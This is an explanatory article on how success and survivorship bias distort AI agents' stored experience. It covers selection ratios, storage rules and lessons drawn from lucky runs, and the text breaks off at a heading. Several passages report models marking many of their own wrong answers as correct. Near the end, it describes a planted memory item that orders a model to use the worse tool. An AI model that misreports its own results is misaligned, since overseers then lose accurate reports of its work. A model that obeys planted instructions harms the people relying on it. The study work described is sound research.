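# Survivorship and success bias in the stored experience of AI agents

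## How a record of past decisions comes to misstate the results

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with tools, such as by running code, querying a database or sending a message, and reads the results. The model's parameters usually stay fixed between tasks, so anything the agent carries over must be stored outside the model. Many agents therefore have an experience store, a set of records of past decisions and outcomes that the agent can consult before it acts. Some stores hold step-by-step records of whole runs, while others hold lessons, short pieces of advice that a model writes from a past run and saves alongside the full record or in place of it. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists designs of both kinds going back to 2023, including Reflexion, in which the model writes comments on the feedback it received; ExpeL, which draws insights from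 successful and failed runs; and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves reusable routines.

An agent can reliably estimate how often an action succeeds from its stored records only if those records resemble the decisions it actually took, and often they don't. Success bias is the over-representation of good outcomes in what an agent records, keeps or retrieves. An action with nine successes in ten records may therefore look safe even though its base rate, the share of all such decisions that succeed, recorded or not, is lower.

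Success bias often leads to survivorship bias, the older and more general error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a selection. The standard illustration comes from the Second World War. Planes hit in a vital part tended not to return, so the holes on returning aircraft were mostly in places where a hit did little harm. In memoranda reprinted in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, the statistician Abraham Wald showed how to estimate the danger of a hit from the survivors' damage and the number of planes that had set out. In one example, 400 planes left, 380 returned, and each hit had about a 15 percent chance of downing a plane. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found a solid factual basis for the popular story but little evidence for its best scenes, in which Wald corrects the generals.

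### From a decision to a belief

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a memory into formation, when the agent writes something down; evolution, when it reworks what it wrote; and retrieval, when it later looks some of it up. To find where outcomes go missing, we also have to look at the choice and its outcome, which come before formation, and at what the model comes to expect, which comes after retrieval. Suppose an agent looks after a company's nightly data jobs. When a job fails, the agent can either rerun it or patch the script that feeds it, and it chooses to patch the script.

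That choice already loses some information, because nobody will find out whether a rerun would have worked that night. Outcomes that are observed only when someone makes a particular decision are called selective labels, and the problem is much older than AI agents. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, an example in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have turned up in court, the case that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. Results for the option the agent did take are also biased. Agents and people choose an action where it looks promising, so its results in those cases overstate how well it would work in every case. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective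 Labels* (2026) addresses a harder version, in which the judge acted on information missing from the file, so two defendants with similar files may differ in whatever determined who was released. An agent that drops an option after a few early failures may also never gather the results that would correct its low estimate of that option, which is called the hot-stove effect.

A patched job can finish and still load the wrong figures, so completion doesn't show that the patch worked. Outside benchmarks there is often no answer key, and the model that did the work also grades it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent.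 The procedure for establishing the correct answers differed somewhat between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but all three accepted a large share of their own errors. Each failure stored as a success makes the failure count one too low and the success count one too high.

If an agent saves its record only at the end of a run, a run that crashes halfway leaves no record. Even a finished run is rarely stored whole. In the scheme of Hu and colleagues, formation means extracting what seems likely to be useful later. *Belief Memory* (2026) also criticises current systems for saving each entry as one settled conclusion and discarding the alternatives. The store then holds "the patch fixed it" but not the possibility that an upstream server had recovered by itself.

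As stores grow, many systems merge near-duplicate entries and delete those with low utility. Merging twelve write-ups into one note, such as "Patching the script fixes this fault," keeps the advice but loses the number of cases behind it. Deleting low-utility entries disproportionately removes failures if the utility score rises with success.

A month later another job fails and the agent searches its store. This step, retrieval, selects a small number of stored records to give the model for the present decision. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats retrieval as a research question separate from recording, and the search can be skewed even when the store is sound. The database agent that Asadolahi and colleagues built for a later experiment received four records. Four records are too few to estimate any rate well, and the estimate is worse if the search favors highly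 rated episodes.

An agent can also misjudge its chances when it turns the records it sees into a forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose tasks that each model had an even chance of being able to solve, and kept earlier contracts and results in view. At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of its own success was still above 50 percent. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet line and GPT-4.5, learned to decline more contracts and earned more as a result. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the losses came mainly from the forecasts. The study tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better.

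People make a related mistake even when somebody explains the selection to them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, ran an investment game in which a project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to 22 or more. Each player sees one die and a file of past projects, but the file covers only projects in which somebody invested, and the earlier investor may have seen a different die. Under these rules, 16.5 percent of all projects succeed. If earlier players invested only when their own die showed 8 or more, 36 percent of the projects on file would be successes. The experimenters told the players how the file was compiled, but the players still relied on it and invested too readily. When an unbiased computer player replaced one human in three, the naive players did worse, because a better judge of projects produces a file with a higher success rate. An agent that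 gets better at choosing when to act should likewise expect its own log to overstate the chance of success more.

### The selection ratio

A short calculation gives the size of the distortion. Let *N* be the number of decisions and *p* the base rate. Suppose some stage lets a success through with probability *s* and a failure with probability *f*. On average *Nps* successes and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* failures come out at the other end. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success among the records that are left:

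odds after the stage = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *s*/*f*

The fraction *s*/*f* is the selection ratio, the chance that a success passes the stage divided by the chance that a failure does. The next stage starts from these new odds and multiplies them by its own ratio, so over a whole chain

odds the agent sees = true odds × ratio of stage 1 × ratio of stage 2 × …

with each ratio taken among the records that reached that stage. Statisticians know the same rule in logarithms, where the ratios add. *Local Uncertainty Sampling for Large-Scale Multi-Class Logistic Regression* (2016) uses it to discard data on purpose, so that a very large model fit becomes cheaper. There the analysts set the probabilities themselves and can take the distortion out again afterwards. Inverse probability weighting, which counts each record in proportion to one divided by its chance of having been recorded, depends on the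 same knowledge, and the owner of an agent's log seldom has it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and 600 succeed. Each success has a 0.9 probability of being stored, and each failure has a 0.3 probability. A stored success is also twice as likely to be retrieved as a stored failure.

| | Successes | Failures | Odds | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 600 | 400 | 1.5 | 60% |
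| Records in the store | 540 | 120 | 4.5 | 82% |
| In ten retrieved records, on average | 9 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Neither stage looks outrageous taken singly. The store even holds 120 failures, which an engineer glancing through it might take as proof of balance.

The effect of the same combined ratio of 6 depends on the base rate. An action that works 10 percent of the time appears to work 40 percent of the time. An action that works 95 percent of the time appears to work 99 percent of the time, so a failure that happens once in 20 attempts appears only once in 115. That difference matters a great deal if the failure has serious consequences. If the store keeps no failures, *f* is zero, the ratio is infinite, and every action with a base rate above zero appears to succeed every time, so the base rate cannot be calculated from the stored records alone.

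The store reliably shows which action works better only if the ratio is the same for each. Suppose patching works 60 percent of the time and rerunning works 70 percent. The system logs every rerun automatically, but the agent writes up its own patches and, as above, records successes at three times the rate of failures. The store then shows success rates of 82 percent for patching and 70 percent for rerunning, so the worse option looks better.

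The same formula covers mistaken grades if it is applied to the records the agent trusts. Asadolahi and colleagues measured this on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent must turn into database queries. The agent marked 90 percent of its right episodes as correct, but also 76 percent of its wrong ones. The selection ratio is therefore only about 1.2, so the grade hardly separates good records from bad. With the agent's underlying error rate of 32 percent, the formula predicts that 28 percent of the trusted records are wrong. The measured share was 42 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, in which wrong records that the agent trusts lead it into new errors, some of which it then also trusts. A version of the formula that includes this feedback predicts 45 percent. All the trusted records are marked "correct", so counting the marks would give a success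 rate of 100 percent.

### More records with the same skew

Missing records do not by themselves bias the store. If the agent saved a random tenth of its 1,000 decisions, successes and failures would have the same 0.1 chance of being saved, so the ratio of those chances would be 1 and the store would hold about 60 successes and 40 failures. Chance could move the share of successes up or down by up to about nine points, and a larger random sample would reduce that error.

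A larger skewed log doesn't shrink its error at all. With a million decisions the store in the table would hold 540,000 successes and 120,000 failures, still 82 percent, and the usual formula would attach a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point to the wrong figure. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, caught real surveys in this position. By May 2021 a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 stayed close to the official count. They split the error of any such average into three factors:

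error = correlation between having a record and being a success × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × standard deviation of the outcome

Here *n* is the number of records. For the agent's store, the three factors are 0.62, 0.72 and 0.49. Their product is 0.22, the 22-point gap between 60 and 82 percent. The number of records affects the error only through the share of all decisions that the store covers, so a log that grew from 660 records to 660,000 at the same coverage would still be off by 22 points. Bradley and colleagues also estimated that a random sample of fewer than ten people would have had the same typical error as the Facebook survey in April 2021. By the same calculation, the agent's 660 records are about as accurate as five decisions picked at random.

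More records also make the agent more confident in a biased estimate. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that in election polls, if coverage and correlation stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. The agent's estimate is about 15 standard errors from the truth with 660 records and about 460 with 660,000.

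### Why risky methods look good among survivors

When results vary in size, rather than being plain successes or failures, selection can also make risky methods look better than they are. Jerker Denrell, a scholar of organisations, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that managers learn from the firms they can observe, which are the ones that survived. Among survivors, risky practices can appear to go with high performance even if they have no relation to performance across all firms.

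Suppose 100 firms follow a cautious practice and each earns 10. Another 100 follow a risky practice, and half of them earn 30 while half lose 10, so the average is again 10. If the firms that lose money close, a survey of the remaining firms shows the cautious ones earning 10 and the risky ones earning 30. If only 40 of the risky firms earn 30 and the other 60 lose 10, the risky practice averages 6, which is worse than the cautious one, but its survivors still earn 30. An agent's stored experience is biased in the same way when it keeps only runs that score above some threshold, because it leaves out each method's low-scoring runs.

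Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, traces the idea to a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning over sceptics. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly required the same traits, since it takes persistence and persuasion to lose a great deal of other people's money on a bad project. He tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth. A trait that every success shares may be just as common among the failures, and a record of successes alone can't show whether it is.

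### Examples and evidence

A file that leaves out failures can still give an agent examples of how to do a task, just as a cook can make a soufflé from a recipe that has worked without seeing the ones that failed. But the agent can't reliably use the file to estimate how often a method works.

A high selection ratio mostly helps when records are used as examples, provided the successes are real. On BIRD, Asadolahi and colleagues' agent answered 52.4 percent of questions correctly without memory and 54.0 percent with a memory it had graded itself. The score rose to 56.9 percent when they withdrew the "correct" mark from records with warning signs, such as a query that crashed or came back empty, because the stricter selection improved the examples. But when records are used as evidence, the ratio has to be 1 or known, and every improvement in the filter makes a raw count of the surviving records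 less like the base rate.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence from guidance in its prompts. In one condition, the agent receives past records with their observed outcomes and an instruction to use them as evidence. In others, it receives a model-written digest of similar runs, under a heading such as "Avoidance Rules", and an instruction to treat it as guidance. Such instructions set how the agent should read the material, but they can't restore records of failures that an earlier stage removed.

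An agent often has to use the same few records to learn how to patch a script and to decide whether to patch it. Suppose a patch that works saves an hour and one that fails wastes two. At the 90 percent success rate in the retrieved records, patching saves 42 minutes on average, but at the true rate of 60 percent it loses 12. An agent that trusts the retrieved rate will patch, and will lose time on average even if it follows the stored procedure correctly.

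## Agents that store only their successful runs

Many designers deliberately keep failures out of an experience store. Agent Workflow Memory, for example, builds its reusable routines from successful runs alone, and *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) lists learning only from successes among the common shortcomings of earlier systems. An agent usually reads retrieved records as worked examples and has room for only a handful, so designers leave out failed runs, which would take the place of good examples and may teach a wrong method.

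*Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of coding agents, cites evidence that the quality of stored experience matters more than its amount and warns that unchecked records spread errors to later tasks. *MemGuard* (2026) tested its memory system with and without a verifier that checks each record before admitting it. Removing the verifier lowered performance more than removing any other tested part except the upkeep that deals with duplicate, stale and conflicting records.

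### Four storage rules, three agents

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents through long streams of tasks and compared rules for what to store. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about hospital patients by writing code that searches electronic health records. It handled 2,392 questions and retrieved four past runs for each. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds. It handled 2,000 traffic scenes and retrieved one past run for each. The third agent identifies the type of attack from measurements of connected devices' network traffic. It handled 1,200 cases and retrieved three past runs for each.

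Every agent started with 100 or 180 records prepared from training data. Under the fixed-memory rule it added no records, and under the store-everything rule it added every run it finished. Under a third rule, a language model decided which runs to store. The health-records agent made this decision itself by signaling that it had completed the task, while for the other two agents a model judged the result. The strict rule stored a run only if its output matched the known right answer closely enough, a check that stood in for a careful human reviewer.

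| Storage rule | Health records: correct | Records at end | Driving: successful | Records at end | Network intrusion: correct | Records at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 100 | 40.5% | 180 | 60.3% | 100 |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 2,411 | 32.5% | 2,125 | 60.0% | 1,300 |
| Model as filter | 31.4% | 1,881 | 37.0% | 1,161 | 60.7% | 1,083 |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 1,012 | 50.9% | 1,178 | 63.3% | 860 |

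For the health-records and driving agents, storing everything was worse than never adding a record. The driving results also show the effect of quality apart from quantity, because the model filter and the strict filter left stores of almost the same size but led to success rates 14 points apart. The model filter checked only whether the path headed roughly toward the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. The researchers scored the agent on a stricter standard, closeness to the true path, and it did worse with the model filter than with its original 180 records.

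Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following, meaning that agents copy what they retrieve. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the stored output. For the health-records agent, they measured the resemblance between outputs with a program that detects copied code. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar questions often have similar right answers.

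Two further tests on the driving agent give stronger evidence. In one, the researchers replaced the stored path in each retrieved record with the true one, and the agent immediately did better. Under the store-everything and model-filter rules, the performance gap between the agent's real memory and the corrected memory widened over time, as errors from old runs passed into new ones. Under the strict rule the gap closed, and after about 2,000 scenes the agent did slightly better with its own runs than with the corrected ones. In the other test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in a fixed memory, and performance fell within 500 scenes. A growing store also makes copying more likely, since the agent can find a closer match for each new task.

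Deleting records helped too, but only with a good grader. Under strict grading, the researchers removed any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results, and health-records accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent. When they also removed rarely used records, only 248 remained in the store, and accuracy was 42.9 percent. When a model did the grading, deleting records by their past results cut the intrusion agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

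The experiment used old models, mostly GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers repeated the comparison of fixed memory with strict filtering on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same trend, but only for the driving agent. Later studies with other agents and tasks broadly agree that the content of the records matters, though they differ on how much harm bad records do.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* gave Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model from 2026, 30 everyday tasks in simulated phone and web apps. The model completed 23 percent of them without advice, 40 percent with correct advice and 20 percent with deliberately wrong advice. That is about five more tasks with correct advice and about one fewer with wrong advice, so this small test is much stronger evidence that good records help than that bad ones do harm.

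Asadolahi and colleagues found a larger harm in their database agent. It got 32 percent of questions wrong when none of the four records it retrieved was a trusted mistake, and 61 percent wrong when all four were. The error rate rose on simple, moderate and challenging questions alike. Some of the increase may still come from the databases themselves, since an agent that misreads a database will store wrong answers about it and then give more of them.

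Filtering can also happen after retrieval. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tested a step that compares each retrieved record with the current task and then keeps it whole, reduces it to general guidance or leaves it out. The step reduced forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities as new experience builds up) in all three agents tested.

### A perfect store from an agent that usually fails

The strict filter leaves good examples but poor evidence of how reliable the agent is. Nearly every record in the health-records store is correct, except for any runs that reached the right answer by a wrong route, yet the agent that filled the store answered only 39 percent of its questions correctly. The strict stores of the driving and intrusion agents look just as good, although those agents succeeded 51 and 63 percent of the time. None of the three stores contains a known failure, so their success rates look the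 same.

This matters when an agent uses its records to decide whether to act. Suppose a hospital lets the health-records agent either answer a clinician directly or pass the question to a human analyst. The agent retrieves four similar runs, and all four are correct. If it treats them as evidence of its reliability, it will answer directly, and on questions like those in the experiment it will be wrong about 60% of the time.

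The store wouldn't reveal a decline either. If a change to the hospital's database cut the agent's accuracy to 10 percent, every newly stored run would still be correct, and the only change would be that the store grew more slowly.

Anyone who also knows how many tasks the agent attempted can work out its success rate from that growth. Wald, too, needed the number of planes that had set out. The strict health-records store gained 912 records over 2,392 questions, or 38 percent, which is close to the measured accuracy. The intrusion store gained 760 records over 1,200 cases, which matches the measured 63.3 percent. But an agent that sees four retrieved records sees neither the number of records added nor the number of tasks attempted. Deletion also prevents the calculation, because the 248 records left in a store after 2,392 questions can't be used to work out how many the agent got right.

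Even the store-everything rule added 81 fewer records than there were health-records questions and 55 fewer than there were driving scenes, perhaps because some runs never finished.

### When the agent grades its own runs

Most working agents have to grade themselves, so the model-filter results are closer to ordinary practice. That filter performed poorly for the health-records agent. It admitted 1,781 of the 2,392 runs, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. Even if the filter admitted every correct run, at least 1,031 of the admitted runs, or 58 percent, were wrong. By the same arithmetic, the selection ratio was at most about 1.6.

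Accuracy was still more than twice as high as when the agent stored every run, probably because the filter removed runs the agent couldn't finish, which would make especially poor examples. A weak filter can thus improve an agent's work a good deal even when its "completed" label is very weak evidence that the work was right.

Asadolahi and colleagues call the feedback from false successes memory reward inflation, since the stored grade acts as a reward that steers later behavior. They describe the loop with two short formulas. Let *p* be the share of trusted records that are wrong, and *e* the agent's error rate on new tasks. For their database agent, which passed 76 percent of its wrong answers and 90 percent of its right ones, the formulas are:

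*e* = 0.32 + 0.38*p*

wrong share of newly trusted records = 0.76*e* / (0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*))

In the first round, 28 percent of the trusted records are wrong, as a calculation without feedback predicts. Putting 28 percent back into the first formula raises the error rate to 43 percent and the wrong share of the next batch to 39 percent. After further rounds, the share settles at about 45 percent because this agent depends only moderately on its memory. In the same model, the share could approach 100 percent for an agent that depends much more strongly on its memory.

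One way to repair the store is to have a stronger model regrade it. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on 300 answers to factual questions. The original model had marked 144 of them as correct, but only 15 of those were. The correlation between the original marks and the truth was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Regrading with GPT-5.4 raised the correlation to 0.32, while averaging the grades of three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes raised it only to 0.27.

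The extra judges helped so little because their mistakes overlapped with one another and with those in the original grades. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21 percent of the time. Adjusting all the grades by one formula can't help, because a right and a wrong answer with the same grade would still share a grade afterwards. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

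For the database agent, the researchers relied on warning signs that don't depend on a model's opinion. Besides crashes and empty results, they flagged queries that searched for a name absent from the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from another record. Of the flagged records, 90 percent were wrong, compared with about 46 percent of all records. Withdrawing trust from flagged records pays off on average if the share that is truly wrong exceeds

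*h* / (*g* + *h*)

where *g* is the gain from demoting a wrong record and *h* is the loss from demoting a good one. If the two are equal, the threshold is one half, so this check clears it easily. But the check misses many wrong records, which remain in the store marked as correct.

### What failed runs add

Keeping only successes also loses advice. Fang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that tries to check out without a payment method, gets an error, adds a card and succeeds. Both the mistake and the recovery are worth recording. Another agent empties a cart one item at a time when a single command would do. That run counts as a success, so a filter based on outcomes will store the slow method as an example to copy.

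Their system writes separate tips from clean successes, recoveries and inefficient successes. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, it raised GPT-4.1's task success from 69.6 to 73.2 percent. The share of scenarios in which the agent solved every version of a task rose from 50.0 to 64.3 percent. These comparisons varied the scope of the tips and how they were retrieved, so they don't show how much the failures contributed. When no outcome label is available, the system infers one from the agent's own reflections, which reintroduces the problem of self-grading.

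Other studies in 2026 compared the two kinds of experience directly. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 requests that each needed several software tools, which the agent had to find among hundreds. After every 20 tasks, a model reviewed the runs without seeing the right answers and wrote lessons from the steps that had worked and those that hadn't, so a run could produce either kind of lesson whether it succeeded or failed. Each condition covered 720 tasks.

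| Lessons supplied | Needed tools found | Tool calls that were right | Turns per task | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

All three kinds of memory improved the answers, but the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. The effects on how the agent worked were clearer. Lessons from failures led it to search more widely and find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes led it to make fewer wrong calls and finish sooner. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) also found little difference between the two when it tested a small model on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Accuracy was 50.8 percent with successes alone and 51.6 percent with failures alone, a gap smaller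 than the margin reported for the first figure.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared memories built from an agent's successful runs, its failed runs or both. The agent did 50 practice runs in a crafting game based on Minecraft and 50 in simulated science experiments. Failed runs alone led to higher scores than successful runs alone, and both together led to the highest. Without memory, the agent solved 72 percent of the crafting tasks with familiar target items. If its success rate in practice was similar, the crafting memory built from failures drew on fewer runs than the one built from successes.

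Lessons from failures are also easier to get wrong. Each run has only one label, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess which of many actions caused the failure, or whether it was bad luck. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that works. The agent followed the lesson and failed, although a successful run in the same collection showed the procedure working.

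To measure this kind of harm, Lee and colleagues counted regressions, tasks that the agent usually solves without memory but fails with it. When the agent saw lessons without the runs behind them, regressions were most common if all the lessons came from failures, at 9.3 percent in the crafting game and 9.4 percent in the science experiments. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the run behind it and to the full record. The agent is instructed to look these up when a lesson comes from a failure, conflicts with another lesson or lacks a needed detail. When the same failure lessons came with these links, the rates fell to 7.1 and 8.9 percent.

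Memory doesn't cause all of these regressions, because an agent's results vary from run to run. When run again without memory, the agent failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had previously solved across the study's eight test sets. The researchers therefore also examined 355 failures with memory on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without it. A model acting as judge traced 52 percent of them to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often one that was wrong. Stored lessons still raised the average score overall, from 79.5 without memory to 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace, which adds access to the evidence behind them.

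*More Memory, Worse Agents* goes further and stores no lessons. Its system keeps every training run with its outcome and retrieves similar runs for each new task. It then either shows them to the agent directly or writes temporary advice, which may describe actions to imitate, set out a plan or warn against past mistakes. It picks among these options according to what worked on similar tasks. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, this system succeeded on 59.9 percent of tasks, compared with 53.5 percent for memories of raw runs, 49.0 percent for stored lessons and 49.3 percent for the two together.

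In a separate comparison, saving the advice for later use lowered success in all four settings tested, in one from 54.7 to 26.7 percent. The researchers suspect a process they call error reproduction, in which a wrong rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and a model that later studies the run writes the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Their records fit this account, because rules descended from suspect rules were more often suspect themselves, but that association doesn't establish the cause.

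Filtering the stored rules gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before storage, the success rate with stored rules on a shopping benchmark rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But adding a fixed set of filtered rules to the system that normally discards its advice lowered the success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

The raw-run memory in that study kept failures as well as successes, and it beat a standard agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This qualifies the finding by Xiong and colleagues that storing everything does harm. Their agents received past runs as demonstrations that paired each task with its output but didn't show whether the run had succeeded. The harm they measured may come largely from the failures being unlabelled, rather than from storing failures at all.

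An agent that also stores lessons from its failures still can't work out its success rate from the stored lessons. The memory in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* holds at most ten lessons from successes and ten from failures, however many of each the agent has had. A full store therefore suggests a 50 percent success rate, although the agent answered 73 percent of its requests correctly. The rate can be calculated from WikiTrace's full records, because each is labeled as a success or failure, but only if the agent or its owner counts all of them and the labels are right.

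## Lessons written after a lucky or unlucky run

A run can be correctly labeled a success or failure and still lead to a bad lesson, because chance can make a good decision fail or a bad one succeed. An agent that writes a lesson after each run has to distinguish the quality of its decisions from luck, usually based on a single outcome. People often judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known beforehand, which psychologists call outcome bias.

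Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician operated. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they had been given the same odds both times. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings for the two endings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original study. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision higher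 when the patient lived.

Outcomes carry information when the odds are unknown. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing a card from a deck is informative to someone who doesn't know how many of the cards are red, but not to someone who knows the deck is ordinary. An agent with a long log is close to knowing the odds. In a sample task from *Lessons from Luck*, one tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and its rival in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2 to 83.8 percent. It would take 95 failures in a row to bring it below the rival's 60.4 percent, though a much shorter streak would suggest that the tool had broken.

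In the log, the new failure is one entry among 241. But a lesson such as "switch to the other tool after an error" doesn't include the number of runs behind it, so an agent may follow a rule based on a single run for as long as the rule stays in the store.

### How ReasoningBank writes lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely cited system of this kind. After each task, a model labels the run a success or a failure without seeing the right answer. A model then writes a few memory items, following one of two instructions depending on the label. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice. The system stores the items and, for a new task, retrieves those from the most similar past tasks.

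After a failure, the model's instruction is to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat. That makes sense if the agent made a mistake, but if the agent made a sound choice and was unlucky, a model that follows the instruction will look for a fault that isn't there.

The method helps on average. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0 percent of the time without memory, 46.5 percent with lessons from successes, and 49.7 percent when it also had lessons from failures. The success and failure labels were right only 72.7 percent of the time. In simulations, the success rate hardly changed as label accuracy varied from 70 to 90 percent, although perfect labels gave the best result. These averages don't show what happens when a good decision fails because of bad luck.

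### A test with assigned luck

*Lessons from Luck*, a study from October 2026, isolates lessons written after a lucky or unlucky run. Each of its 256 synthetic worlds is a routine job, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, with two interchangeable tools. A log gives the results of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent, with a gap of at least 15 percentage points in every world. The tools cost the same, and one more success or failure could never change which was better.

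For each world, the study scripted four versions of a previous run, in which the agent picked either the better or the worse tool and the tool either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run under ReasoningBank's instructions, with two small changes, one of which allowed it to name the tools. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run.

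The plan, code and worlds were deposited publicly before the main experiment, so nobody could choose the analysis after seeing the results. Eleven endpoints, each a model served through one provider, gave 90,084 valid answers.

A model that has just seen a failure might switch tools even without a lesson. To allow for this, some sessions received an irrelevant memory item instead, a true fact about the same line of work in the same format. These sessions saw the same log and the same previous result as the ones with the lesson, so any consistent difference in their choices comes from the memory item. The study compares how much the previous outcome mattered with the lesson and with the irrelevant item:

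effect = (worse-tool rate after a failure − rate after a success, with the lesson) − (the same difference with the irrelevant item)

When the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance, models with the lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of next runs, compared with 0.4 percent for models with the irrelevant item. The comparison gives (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9.7 to 12.6. Models given a lesson written from a successful run of the same tool also chose the worse tool in 0.4 percent of next runs, so simply having a lesson wasn't the cause.

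The lesson had this effect only when the previous run had failed. After a successful run, models with the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2 percent of the time. Part of the effect may therefore come from seeing the failure mentioned twice. The study did not test this by including a memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice.

Lessons written after lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect on tool choice. Models chose that tool again in 0.4 percent of runs with the lesson and 0.3 percent with the irrelevant item. The estimated effect was 0.2 points, and its interval included zero.

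Most of the harm occurred in the half of the worlds where the log lacked a sentence describing failures as independent, one-off events. The effect of a chance failure was 4.2 points with that sentence and 18.1 points without it. In the worlds without it, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool that had just failed was still down, so not every switch was a clear mistake. Still, the lesson contained no observation that the model didn't already have, and models with the irrelevant item almost never switched.

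### Which models carried the luck forward

The average covers large differences between models. Six endpoints showed a clear effect, from 10.5 points for Grok 4.7 to 35.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max. For the other five, the study established that the effect was below its preset margin of 10 points. Three of these, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never chose the worse tool in any of the four conditions used for the estimate. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had small positive effects, of 4.7 and 3.1 points. Each model read only lessons it had written, so these figures don't show whether a model wrote better lessons or read bad ones more critically.

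The printed examples suggest that both matter. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that after a backup tool fails, the agent should try the other one in the same run. That advice is sensible in the middle of a run, but in the next session the agent applied it to the start of a new run and began with the worse tool. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a failure that "One failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool.

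The harmful lessons would be hard to catch by searching their text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67 percent of the lessons it wrote after a chance failure, but never chose that tool. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its lessons after a chance failure, but was still misled.

A common security test would also have missed some of the problem, because a model that ignores a bare order may still accept advice that comes with an explanation. The study planted a memory item in some sessions that told the model to use the worse tool and gave no reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed four times, but both carried chance failures forward through the lessons they wrote themselves.

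### Two rewritten instructions
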